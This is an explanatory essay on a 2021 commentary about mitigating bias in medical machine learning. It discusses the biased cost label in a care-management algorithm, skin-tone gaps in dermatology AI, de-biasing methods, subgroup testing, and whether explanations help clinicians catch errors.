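# Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim on mitigating bias in medical machine learning

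## The 2021 paper and what it means by bias

Hospitals and insurers use machine learning, which fits software to past examples, to read scans, estimate risks and choose which patients get extra attention. Such software can work well on average and still go wrong repeatedly for one kind of patient. In August 2021, Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger, Stefan Feuerriegel and Aaron Kesselheim published a short commentary on this problem, *Mitigating bias in machine learning for medicine*, in Communications Medicine. They follow a medical system from data collection to clinical use and suggest what developers could do about bias at each step.

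Vokinger has doctorates in law and medicine, passed the Zurich bar examination in 2014 and the Swiss medical boards in 2015, and now holds chairs in regulation at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. Feuerriegel heads the Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Management at LMU Munich and was previously an assistant professor at ETH Zurich. Kesselheim, who has degrees in medicine, law and public health, is a professor at Harvard Medical School and leads PORTAL, a research programme on drug and device regulation that he created.

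The commentary has fifteen references and no data of its own, so its recommendations rest on other people's findings or on argument. Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim wrote it because, in their view, earlier studies had concentrated on detecting bias and solutions needed more discussion. This is only partly right. Two months earlier, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) had told health organizations how to list their algorithms, screen them, and retrain or withdraw the biased ones. The study behind the commentary's main example had also reported a tested fix in 2019. The commentary's focus on regulation is newer. Several of its proposals concern what a developer should disclose to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a product reaches patients.

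### A risk score and its errors

Vokinger and colleagues illustrate the basic parts of a prediction system with the Framingham score, which doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease. The score comes from traditional statistics, but it has the same parts as a machine learning model. The training data are records of many past patients. Each record contains a set of predictors (age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking) and a label, which is whether the patient went on to develop the disease. Fitting the model means finding the weights on the predictors that best reproduce the labels. The fitted model then predicts a new patient's risk, for example 12%. A subgroup is any set of patients who share a characteristic, such as women, people over 75 or people with dark skin.

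Vokinger and colleagues use "bias" for systematic errors in how a system classifies subgroups of patients, estimates their risk or makes predictions about them. Suppose that, among patients with a risk score of 12%, 12 in 100 men fall ill and 18 in 100 women do. Every score is wrong about some individuals, but this one understates the risk for women as a group. A doctor who uses it to treat everyone above 15% will miss women who needed treatment.

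The definition does not specify which outcome to measure the error against or which errors should be equal between groups. The choice of outcome matters a great deal. In the example, the score is calibrated for men, because a predicted 12% means 12 in 100. A developer generally has to choose between calibration and equal error rates. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* that a model cannot in general be calibrated within every group and also have equal error rates across groups, unless the groups have the same underlying rate of disease or the predictions are perfect.

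The authors sort the sources of bias into four steps:

1. **Data collection and preparation.** The patients on record may differ from those who will meet the system in practice (sampling bias).
2. **Model development.** The fitting procedure can favour well-represented groups at the expense of small ones.
3. **Model evaluation.** Before authorization, developers test the model on independent patients and look for the errors.
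4. **Deployment.** Patients in the clinic may differ from the training data, or the system's outputs may change practice, so the authors want monitoring to continue after authorization.

### The cost label

The commentary's main example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a study in Science by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. They examined a commercial product that US health systems and insurers used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rank patients by a score. The academic hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools like this to roughly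 200 million people in the United States each year.

The product used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was a proxy label, meaning that it stood in for what the programmes were meant to address, the need for care. It was a reasonable choice because sick people cost more, claims record costs well, and the programmes existed partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

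Obermeyer and colleagues had something outsiders rarely get: the scores, the inputs and the patients' medical records together. Their sample held 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same outcome on average, or in symbols whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where R is the score and Y the outcome. With the next year's costs as Y, the two sides nearly matched. At the median score Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With health as Y they did not match at all. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs agreed: at the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

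Both results are possible because equally sick Black and White patients cost different amounts. At the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients. They had fewer operations in hospital and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap. The study did not measure the causes, but the authors draw on earlier research to suggest transport, the competing demands of jobs and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and distrust of the health system. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately will rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

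In the study's best-known figures, Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold and would have made up 46.5% after correction. The second figure comes from a simulation, and no retrained model reached it. The researchers swapped healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result measures the size of the disparity using illnesses that the researchers could see in the records afterwards.

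To find out what a different label would do, they trained three new models on the hospital's data, holding back a third of it for testing. The models differed only in their labels.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% by score | Share of all costs in that top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits, hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
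| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group and made that group sicker overall. But the group accounted for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%, which matters to a health system that runs the programme to save money.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients there had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index combining health and cost, keeping the sample, predictors and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, and the article reports a hope of building the improvement into the product but no results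 yet from patients.

Doctors did not make up for the score's bias either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the score. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Label choice and the four steps

Vokinger and colleagues tell this story in a few sentences of their introduction but leave out the numbers and the fix. Choosing the label is not one of their four steps, and they don't list changing it among their remedies, which is an odd omission in a paper about solutions.

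Under data preparation, Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim recommend openness about who the training patients are, larger and more diverse datasets, a checklist for the risk of bias, and monitoring error rates in different groups of patients. Label choice could also belong under this heading, since labels are data, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe their fix as changing the data that developers feed the algorithm. But larger and more diverse datasets, at least, would not have fixed the cost algorithm. The gap between illness and spending appears in Black patients' records in general, so a bigger sample only lets the model learn it more exactly. The bias was the same in the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients.

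A representative sample does not remove this bias either. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained care-management models on a nationally representative US survey, and the models inherited the bias. Simple de-biasing methods, which change the training data or procedure so that a model treats groups more equally, reduced it significantly. So one remedy from the commentary's model development step helps here, provided that the developer already knows about the bias.

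Recording more about each patient can even make a model less accurate and less equitable. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares simple and complex models trained on future costs, using the synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The test was whether the models could identify patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Leaving predictors out could improve both accuracy and equity, because extra predictors also help a model learn whatever separates cost from need.

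Comparing error rates between groups would have caught the problem only if the errors had been measured against health, because the algorithm passed when judged on cost. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues warn that no basic check will reveal a wrong target, and that someone has to state what the algorithm should predict and judge it by that. Even then, an average can hide errors within groups. Modenesi and colleagues converted the cost score in the synthetic data into a prediction of illness and found no detectable error overall. But when they grouped similar patients, the score under-predicted illness in the sickest groups, about a third of the yearly patient records, and over-predicted it in the rest. Black patients were overrepresented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it.

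The seriousness of the omission depends on how often labels go wrong. In their work with dozens of organizations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found a badly chosen label "far more common" than the failures that often come from unrepresentative data. But this was the experience of a team already known for finding this problem, not a systematic count across medical algorithms. For software that looks for melanoma in photographs, a biopsy result is a label that closely reflects whether the patient has the disease, so the mix of skin tones in the training images is probably the bigger worry.

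Clinical labels can also be biased. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, note that women can show different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome and receive delayed care as a result, so labels drawn from clinical notes may be skewed by sex. Their framework has five steps: problem selection, data collection, outcome definition, algorithm development and post-deployment considerations. Under outcome definition, the step missing from the 2021 paper, they discuss health costs at length and suggest using the number of chronic diseases instead when the aim is to measure need.

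### Routes to market and the FDA's plan

The four steps are based on the assumption that a regulator makes a decision after evaluation and before deployment. The care-management algorithm doesn't fit this sequence well, since Obermeyer and colleagues don't mention any FDA authorization. Software that counts as a medical device has three main routes to the US market.

To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA used it in February 2020 to authorize the first cardiac ultrasound software that guides its user with AI. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires the manufacturer to show safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical data. Almost all AI devices go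 through 510(k). The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* (2026), reported that 510(k) accounted for 1,376 of the 1,430 devices on the FDA's list through the end of 2025.

Europe has no counterpart to the FDA for medical devices. A manufacturer puts the CE mark on its device to declare that it conforms to EU law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body must first assess that conformity. Notified bodies are private organizations that national authorities designate and manufacturers pay.

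Vokinger and colleagues address their regulatory advice to the FDA, and they cite the agency's Action Plan of January 2021, which covers medical software built on machine learning, as evidence that it had recognized the problem. One of the plan's five parts concerns bias and robustness. In it, the agency acknowledged that systems trained on historical data are "prone to mirroring biases present in the data", and that health care varies with race, ethnicity and socio-economic status. The FDA promised to support research on methods for finding and eliminating bias, through centres at the University of California San Francisco, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. The plan was non-binding and contained no required test, no threshold and no duty to report results by subgroup. Seven months later, Vokinger and colleagues went further and asked that developers disclose during authorization how well a system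 performs for different groups of patients.

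## Bias from training data and model fitting

Sampling bias occurs when the training patients differ from those a system is meant for. Vokinger and colleagues use the example of melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths and which doctors need to find early to cure. A system that has learned to recognize melanoma from photographs of white skin might miss it on darker skin. Vokinger and colleagues don't measure this, but cite a 2018 article in JAMA Dermatology in which Adamson and Smith argued that it was a risk.

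Other kinds of medical software had already failed in this way. In *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) give the example of Face2Gene, which recognizes Down syndrome from a facial photograph. Its accuracy was 80% for Caucasian patients and 36.8% for African patients.

### Measured gaps by skin tone

Three months after the commentary, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, tested leading systems on a new set of images, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). Pathologists had confirmed the diagnoses, and the patients' skin types spanned the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a system scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The systems' AUROCs were 29–40% lower on DDI than in their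 original tests. On images matched for diagnosis and patient demographics, one system scored 0.64 for the two lightest skin types and 0.55 for the two darkest.

Daneshjou and colleagues then tried training methods designed to make models robust, but these did not correct the gaps without diverse training data. Further training on the DDI images did close the gap between light and dark skin, according to the published version, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022). This is good support for the commentary's advice to collect diverse data. However, dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases, and they often supply the labels for training sets. If they labeled new photographs by eye, the labels would contain their mistakes.

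More recent studies still find an average gap in accuracy between skin tones. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies that reported results by skin tone and got an AUROC of 0.89 for types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. These results cover several kinds of skin lesion, not melanoma alone. The difference between specialist clinics (0.90) and smartphone settings (0.81) was slightly larger. There is little evidence on products that the public can use. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, from January 2026, tested ChatGPT and three consumer apps on 34 images per skin-tone group. The tools were right 25.0% of the time on the lightest skin and 18.4% on the darkest. Accuracy was poor for everybody, and with so few images the difference may be due to chance.

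Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, doubt that skin tone is the main problem in dermatology models. Dermatology training sets contain mostly light skin but also mostly cancer-related lesions, so a system that fails on a dark-skinned patient with eczema may never have been trained on eczema. They tested four image models, one of them trained on cancer images, and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers across diagnostic categories. The cancer model scored 0.62 on familiar lesions but 0.21 on unfamiliar conditions. With the diseases held roughly constant, the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by only 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the model, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

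This comparison somewhat understates the case for the skin-tone explanation. The skin-tone test was a choice between malignant and benign, where guessing already scores 0.50, so a gap of 0.14 is a good part of the remaining range. However, the difference between the best and worst of three groups can't be negative, so with 55–77 test images per group, chance alone would produce some gap. Either way, 0.21 is close to guessing among seven categories, and having more dark skin in the cancer images would not have taught the model to recognize eczema.

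Training data can also match the population and still contain too few patients of one kind. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, make this argument about HAM10000, a widely used set of skin images from Australia and Austria. About 5% of its images show darker skin, a share they think may reflect the source population. The set might therefore have no sampling bias, by the commentary's definition, when used for that population. Five models trained on it did worse on darker skin in 167 images from Bogotá.

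The clear gap in their results was in precision, the share of lesions flagged as malignant that are malignant. Low precision means false alarms, although the paper's introduction describes it as missed cancers. Precision is also lower in a group where cancer is rarer, even if the model separates malignant from benign lesions equally well in both groups. The test images also came from another country, so skin tone was not the only difference.

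Equal numbers of images may not be enough either. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2021 experiment with 150 images of lighter skin and 150 of darker skin. Models trained on the lighter set were still better at telling melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer.

### Disclosure, error rates and PROBAST

The openness about training data that Vokinger and colleagues ask for covers the number of patients, their ages, race and ethnicity, and gender.

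The details on this list do not quite suit skin images. Race and ethnicity are rough guides to skin tone, and *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, warns against using them as substitutes for pigmentation. Many developers could not report skin tone because the large image sets lack labels for it, as *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* notes. The Fitzpatrick scale was designed to classify sensitivity to sunlight, and it divides light skin more finely than dark. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, found that how finely developers divide the groups matters when they train a model to classify lesions.

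Tracking error rates by group, which the authors also recommend, requires more patients than one might expect. If a test set contains 50 melanomas on dark skin and the system finds 40 of them, its sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) is 80%, but the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. A regulator needs to know the number of cases to judge how precise the 80% figure is.

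The last data remedy is for developers to complete "reporting checklists, such as PROBAST", the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool. Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim think this would help the FDA and doctors judge the risk of bias from unrepresentative data. But PROBAST, published in 2019, is a tool for assessing studies, not a reporting checklist. Its 20 questions cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and the assessor uses the answers to rate the risk of bias. A reporting checklist tells researchers what to include in a paper, and the current one for prediction models is TRIPOD+AI.

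Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, define "risk of bias" as the potential for systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance, not as unequal errors between groups. Suppose a large, careful study finds that a system catches 90% of melanomas on light skin and 60% on dark skin. The study can have a low risk of bias, because both figures are right, and the developer could submit a faultless PROBAST assessment to the FDA even though the system is badly biased in the commentary's sense.

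PROBAST+AI, the 2025 replacement, separates these meanings. It uses "algorithmic bias" for predictions that benefit or disadvantage certain groups without a justified reason. It splits the assessment in two, with 16 questions on the quality of a model's development and 18 on the risk of bias in its evaluation. Both parts include a question on whether the choice of participants produced a representative dataset, which bears on sampling bias. Moons and colleagues say that the whole tool addresses fairness, but none of the 34 questions they list directly covers performance by group. They suggest that regulators use the tool and have their own reviewers make the assessment, which seems wiser than having developers assess their own models.

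### Fitting to the average

Fitting can leave a model inaccurate for a small group even when the data represent that group accurately. Xu and colleagues explain that a typical algorithm minimizes the sum of all patients' prediction errors. A small group contributes little to that sum.

Take a very crude model with one parameter, θ, which is the risk it assigns to every patient. Group A makes up 90% of the patients, and the best value for it is 0.2. Group B makes up 10%, and its best value is 0.6. If error means the distance from each group's best value, the average squared error is

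0.9(θ − 0.2)² + 0.1(θ − 0.6)².

The average squared error is smallest at θ = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, where it equals 0.0144. This θ is 0.04 away from group A's best value and 0.36 away from group B's.

If the developer gives the two groups equal weight instead, θ moves to 0.40 and the error is 0.20 for both. This error is much smaller than before for group B but five times as large for group A, and the average squared error across patients rises to 0.04.

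The trade-off exists because the model uses one number for both groups. A model that can fit each group separately can use 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B and be accurate for both. Image models with millions of parameters may be able to do something like this, since a photograph shows skin tone along with the lesion. If so, their errors on a small group are more likely to come from a shortage of examples. With 900 patients in A and 100 in B, and similar variation in both, the estimate for B is about three times as noisy, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. Giving the same 100 patients more weight does not reduce this noise, so the developer has to find more patients from B.

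### Oversampling

Besides diverse data, Vokinger and colleagues name two mathematical ways to de-bias a model. The simpler is oversampling, in which the developer copies records from the smaller group until the groups are the same size, then fits the model as usual. In the example, each patient in group B appears nine times and θ moves to 0.40, as it does with equal weights.

Copying patients can lead a flexible model to memorize them instead of learning what they have in common. It also changes the mix of outcomes. If the best values of 0.2 and 0.6 are the true rates of illness, copying raises the rate in the training data from 24% to 40%, and the predicted risks will be too high on average unless the developer corrects them afterwards. PROBAST+AI includes a question about this kind of recalibration for models whose developers have evened out the numbers of ill and healthy patients.

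The commentary cites a 2012 paper by Kamiran and Calders, *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, for oversampling. Kamiran and Calders instead aimed to remove the link between group and outcome from the training data. The developer calculates how many records each combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, then reweights or resamples the records to match.

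In a sample of 1,000 patients from the example, 240 are ill, or 24%. Group B has 60 ill patients out of 100, but would have 24 if illness were unrelated to group. The procedure therefore gives group B's ill patients less weight, and a model fitted to the reweighted data learns a risk of 24% for both groups. This makes sense if the labels record past discrimination, as hiring decisions might, but if 60% of group B really are ill, the model underestimates their risk.

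### Adversarial de-biasing

The second method changes the training procedure, and the commentary cites a 2018 paper by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell for it. Leaving race out of the inputs is not enough, because other variables, such as postcode, can stand in for it. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, notes that demographic information can remain strongly encoded in a model's learned features even when it is not an input.

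Adversarial de-biasing trains two models together. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, describe a version for hospital records:

1. The predictor takes a patient's data and outputs a probability of disease, ŷ.
2. The adversary takes ŷ and the true outcome y, and predicts the patient's group, z.
3. The adversary's weights change so as to reduce its own loss, L_A. This is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that it gave to the patient's actual group.
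4. The predictor's weights change so as to reduce L_P − αL_A, where L_P is its error in predicting disease and α sets how much the de-biasing counts.

The minus sign gives the two models opposing objectives. The predictor lowers its combined loss by predicting disease well and by producing output that is little help in identifying the patient's group. Yang and colleagues add another term, L_P/L_A, to guide the early stage of training.

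The adversary's inputs determine what training equalizes across groups. If the adversary receives only the prediction ŷ, training pushes towards the same distribution of predictions in every group, even where the groups have different rates of disease. If it also receives the true outcome y, the target is equalized odds, where the groups have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

Vokinger and colleagues write that approaches like these make a model account for underrepresented groups and perform better on them. Equal weighting did improve performance for group B in the example, but the adversary's part of the formula does not require such an improvement. Suppose a system finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Raising the second figure to 90% would equalize sensitivity, but so would lowering the first to 70%, which helps nobody. The L_P term discourages this kind of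 lowering, but less so as α grows.

Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim say that de-biasing techniques had only recently emerged and that researchers still had to demonstrate proof of principle and show that the techniques reliably work as intended. Yet their conclusion lists de-biasing among the strategies that should become best practice for any medical machine learning system, and it is hard to see how a method without proof of principle could already qualify.

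### Results at the home hospital and elsewhere

*Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022) reviewed 12 studies, eight of which tried to reduce racial bias. All eight improved their chosen fairness measure. In a model of postpartum depression, for example, reweighting the training data reduced the difference in sensitivity between groups from 19 percentage points to 2. Two studies used methods that act during training, including adversarial de-biasing. In both studies, these methods failed to reduce bias and did worse than the alternatives.

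At first sight, Yang, Soltan and colleagues got a better result with adversarial training. Their model screened emergency patients for COVID-19 using blood tests and vital signs. They trained it on records from Oxford, where 82% of the pre-pandemic patients were White and about 1% were Black, and tested it on 72,223 patients from four NHS hospital groups. This was a validation study, not a clinical trial. They measured fairness by the standard deviations of sensitivity and the false-positive rate across ethnic groups, with zero meaning equal rates.

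| Hospital group | Spread in sensitivity, ordinary → adversarial | Spread in false-positive rate, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (later patients) | 0.0387 → 0.0224 | 0.0574 → 0.0539 |
| Portsmouth | 0.0490 → 0.0480 | 0.0361 → 0.0361 |
| Birmingham | 0.0985 → 0.0975 | 0.0510 → 0.0387 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.0964 → 0.0954 | 0.1039 → 0.0970 |

Overall accuracy fell little, with the AUROC dropping by at most 0.010. But the spread of sensitivity narrowed usefully only in Oxford, where the training data came from. At each of the other three sites it fell by just 0.001. The spread also doesn't show whether patients in the smaller groups gained or patients in the larger ones lost.

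Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), led by a different Yang, ran a much larger test on chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives, including resampling and adversarial methods in which the adversary receives the model's internal features instead of its predictions. For most diagnoses, they counted a model as fair if it missed disease equally often in different groups.

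In Boston, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points in missed cases between patients aged 80–100 and those aged 18–40. Some de-biasing methods closed this gap with a similar AUROC. However, among models that judged whether an X-ray was free of disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, in line with the conflict Modenesi and colleagues point out.

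The gains in fairness did not carry over reliably to the new sites. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, and checked whether the models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was almost perfect (a correlation of 0.98). One model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at nearly the same rate there. In Boston, that error rate was higher by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

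On average, adversarial training still gave the smallest gaps at new sites. Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. A developer who picks a model only because its error rates are equal at the home hospital may therefore miss one that would be fairer elsewhere.

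Labelled examples from the new setting can also help if the model's earlier training suits the task. Kunwor and colleagues kept their image models fixed and trained a simple classifier on top, using ten labelled images for each category of unfamiliar skin condition. A model with broad dermatology training reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41, compared with 0.19 for the cancer model. Kunwor and colleagues did not test whether the extra images narrowed the gap between skin tones.

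## Finding bias before and after a system reaches patients

Since de-biasing that works at one hospital may not work at another, developers also have to look for remaining errors. Vokinger and colleagues want them to test the finished model before authorization, on patients whose data was not used in training. The test should cover subgroups and show which patients get wrong predictions. It can also reveal a faulty predictor, such as readings from a sensor that overestimates oxygen levels in patients with dark skin.

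### Errors by subgroup

A high overall sensitivity can hide poor performance in a smaller group of patients. Suppose a system finds 95% of cases in a group that accounts for 90% of patients with the disease, and 60% of cases in everyone else. Its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. A regulator who sees only this figure will not know that the system misses 40% of cases in the smaller group, eight times the rate in the larger one.

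Reporting the two groups separately solves this only if the test set is big enough. If a fifth of the patients in a test set of 1,000 have the disease, only 20 of those cases come from the smaller group, so the margin of error is even wider than with the 50 melanomas in the earlier example. Narrower groups, such as women over 75 with dark skin, may have two or three cases or none.

Checking many subgroups also produces false leads. If a system works equally well for everyone, a developer who runs 20 subgroup comparisons at the usual 5% significance level will find, on average, one difference by chance. It therefore helps to decide in advance which groups matter most and to recruit extra patients from them. Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim don't discuss numbers of patients at this step.

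### How SHAP and LIME explain a prediction

Error rates show which patients a system fails but not why. To find out why, Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim suggest examining how the model reaches its outputs, and they distinguish interpretability from explainability. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a user to follow, such as a score with a handful of weights or a short decision tree. Explainability is for more complex models, such as those with millions of parameters, where the developer uses a second model to explain the outputs of the first. The commentary names LIME and SHAP as tools for this.

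LIME, from 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of a patient's record, runs the original model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, counting the copies closest to the real patient more heavily. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and might show that a rise in this patient's blood pressure would increase the predicted risk a lot and that a few more years of age would hardly change it.

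SHAP, introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk on average and 24% for one patient. With only the patient's age, it would predict 16%, and with only the blood pressure, 12%. Age adds 6 percentage points if it is added first and 12 if it is added after blood pressure, so SHAP credits it with the average, 9. Blood pressure adds 2 or 8 points and gets 5. The two credits add up to the 14-point difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average. With more predictors, SHAP averages over all the possible orders or estimates that average.

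Vokinger and colleagues warn that mathematical assumptions can make explanations of a model's predictions inaccurate or meaningless. For example, to work out what a model would predict from age alone, SHAP has to fill in the other predictors, such as blood pressure, usually with values from other patients. Common versions treat the predictors as independent, which can create patients who could not exist, such as a newborn with an adult's height. LIME's explanations depend on which altered copies of a patient's data count as close to the original.

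Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim want developers to compare explanations of a model with what clinical research shows. If a model of heart disease ignores smoking, the developer should find out why, and may need to remove a predictor or choose another model. As with race, though, removing a predictor may not be enough. They suggest that using only interpretable models might be better for high-risk systems, citing a 2019 paper by Cynthia Rudin. Rudin argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a complex model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original.

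Neither approach protects against a badly chosen label. An explanation of the care-management score would show that diabetes, kidney failure and earlier hospital stays raised it, which a doctor would find sensible. But the score was biased because it predicted costs, and a simple, fully interpretable model of costs would have had the same bias.

### Whether explanations protect clinicians

Regulators have also hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

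Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with it. A reasonably accurate model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased one made them for the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the age-biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

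| AI advice | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). That range includes a modest benefit, but even a 7-point gain would have left clinicians performing worse than with no AI. The study used artificial bias and patient vignettes. Still, these heatmaps highlighted bones when clinicians were asked about lungs, and real biases will often be harder to spot.

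Feuerriegel's later experiments were more favourable to explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser, Feuerriegel and colleagues asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw the same AI scores, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them.

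The improvement came from radiologists following correct predictions more often, 82.1% of the time with heatmaps and 72.4% without. But they overruled fewer of the wrong predictions, 50.8% with heatmaps and 57.7% without. In the same paper, factory workers inspecting electronic products did better on both counts with heatmaps, overruling 96.9% of wrong predictions instead of 86.4%. This may be because a missing component is easier to check against a heatmap than a faint shadow on a lung.

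Written explanations show a similar pattern. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), again including Feuerriegel, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4 itself got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, but the radiologists who saw this reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for that difference.

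Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain answer and 80.0% with the list.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology answered questions, then saw an AI answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, 23 of 25 doctors kept their answer if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, compared with 8 of 23 if at least one did. The counts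 are small, and the study did not randomize how convincing the sources looked, so doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely both to accept a source as support and to switch.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Three studies found that explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings.

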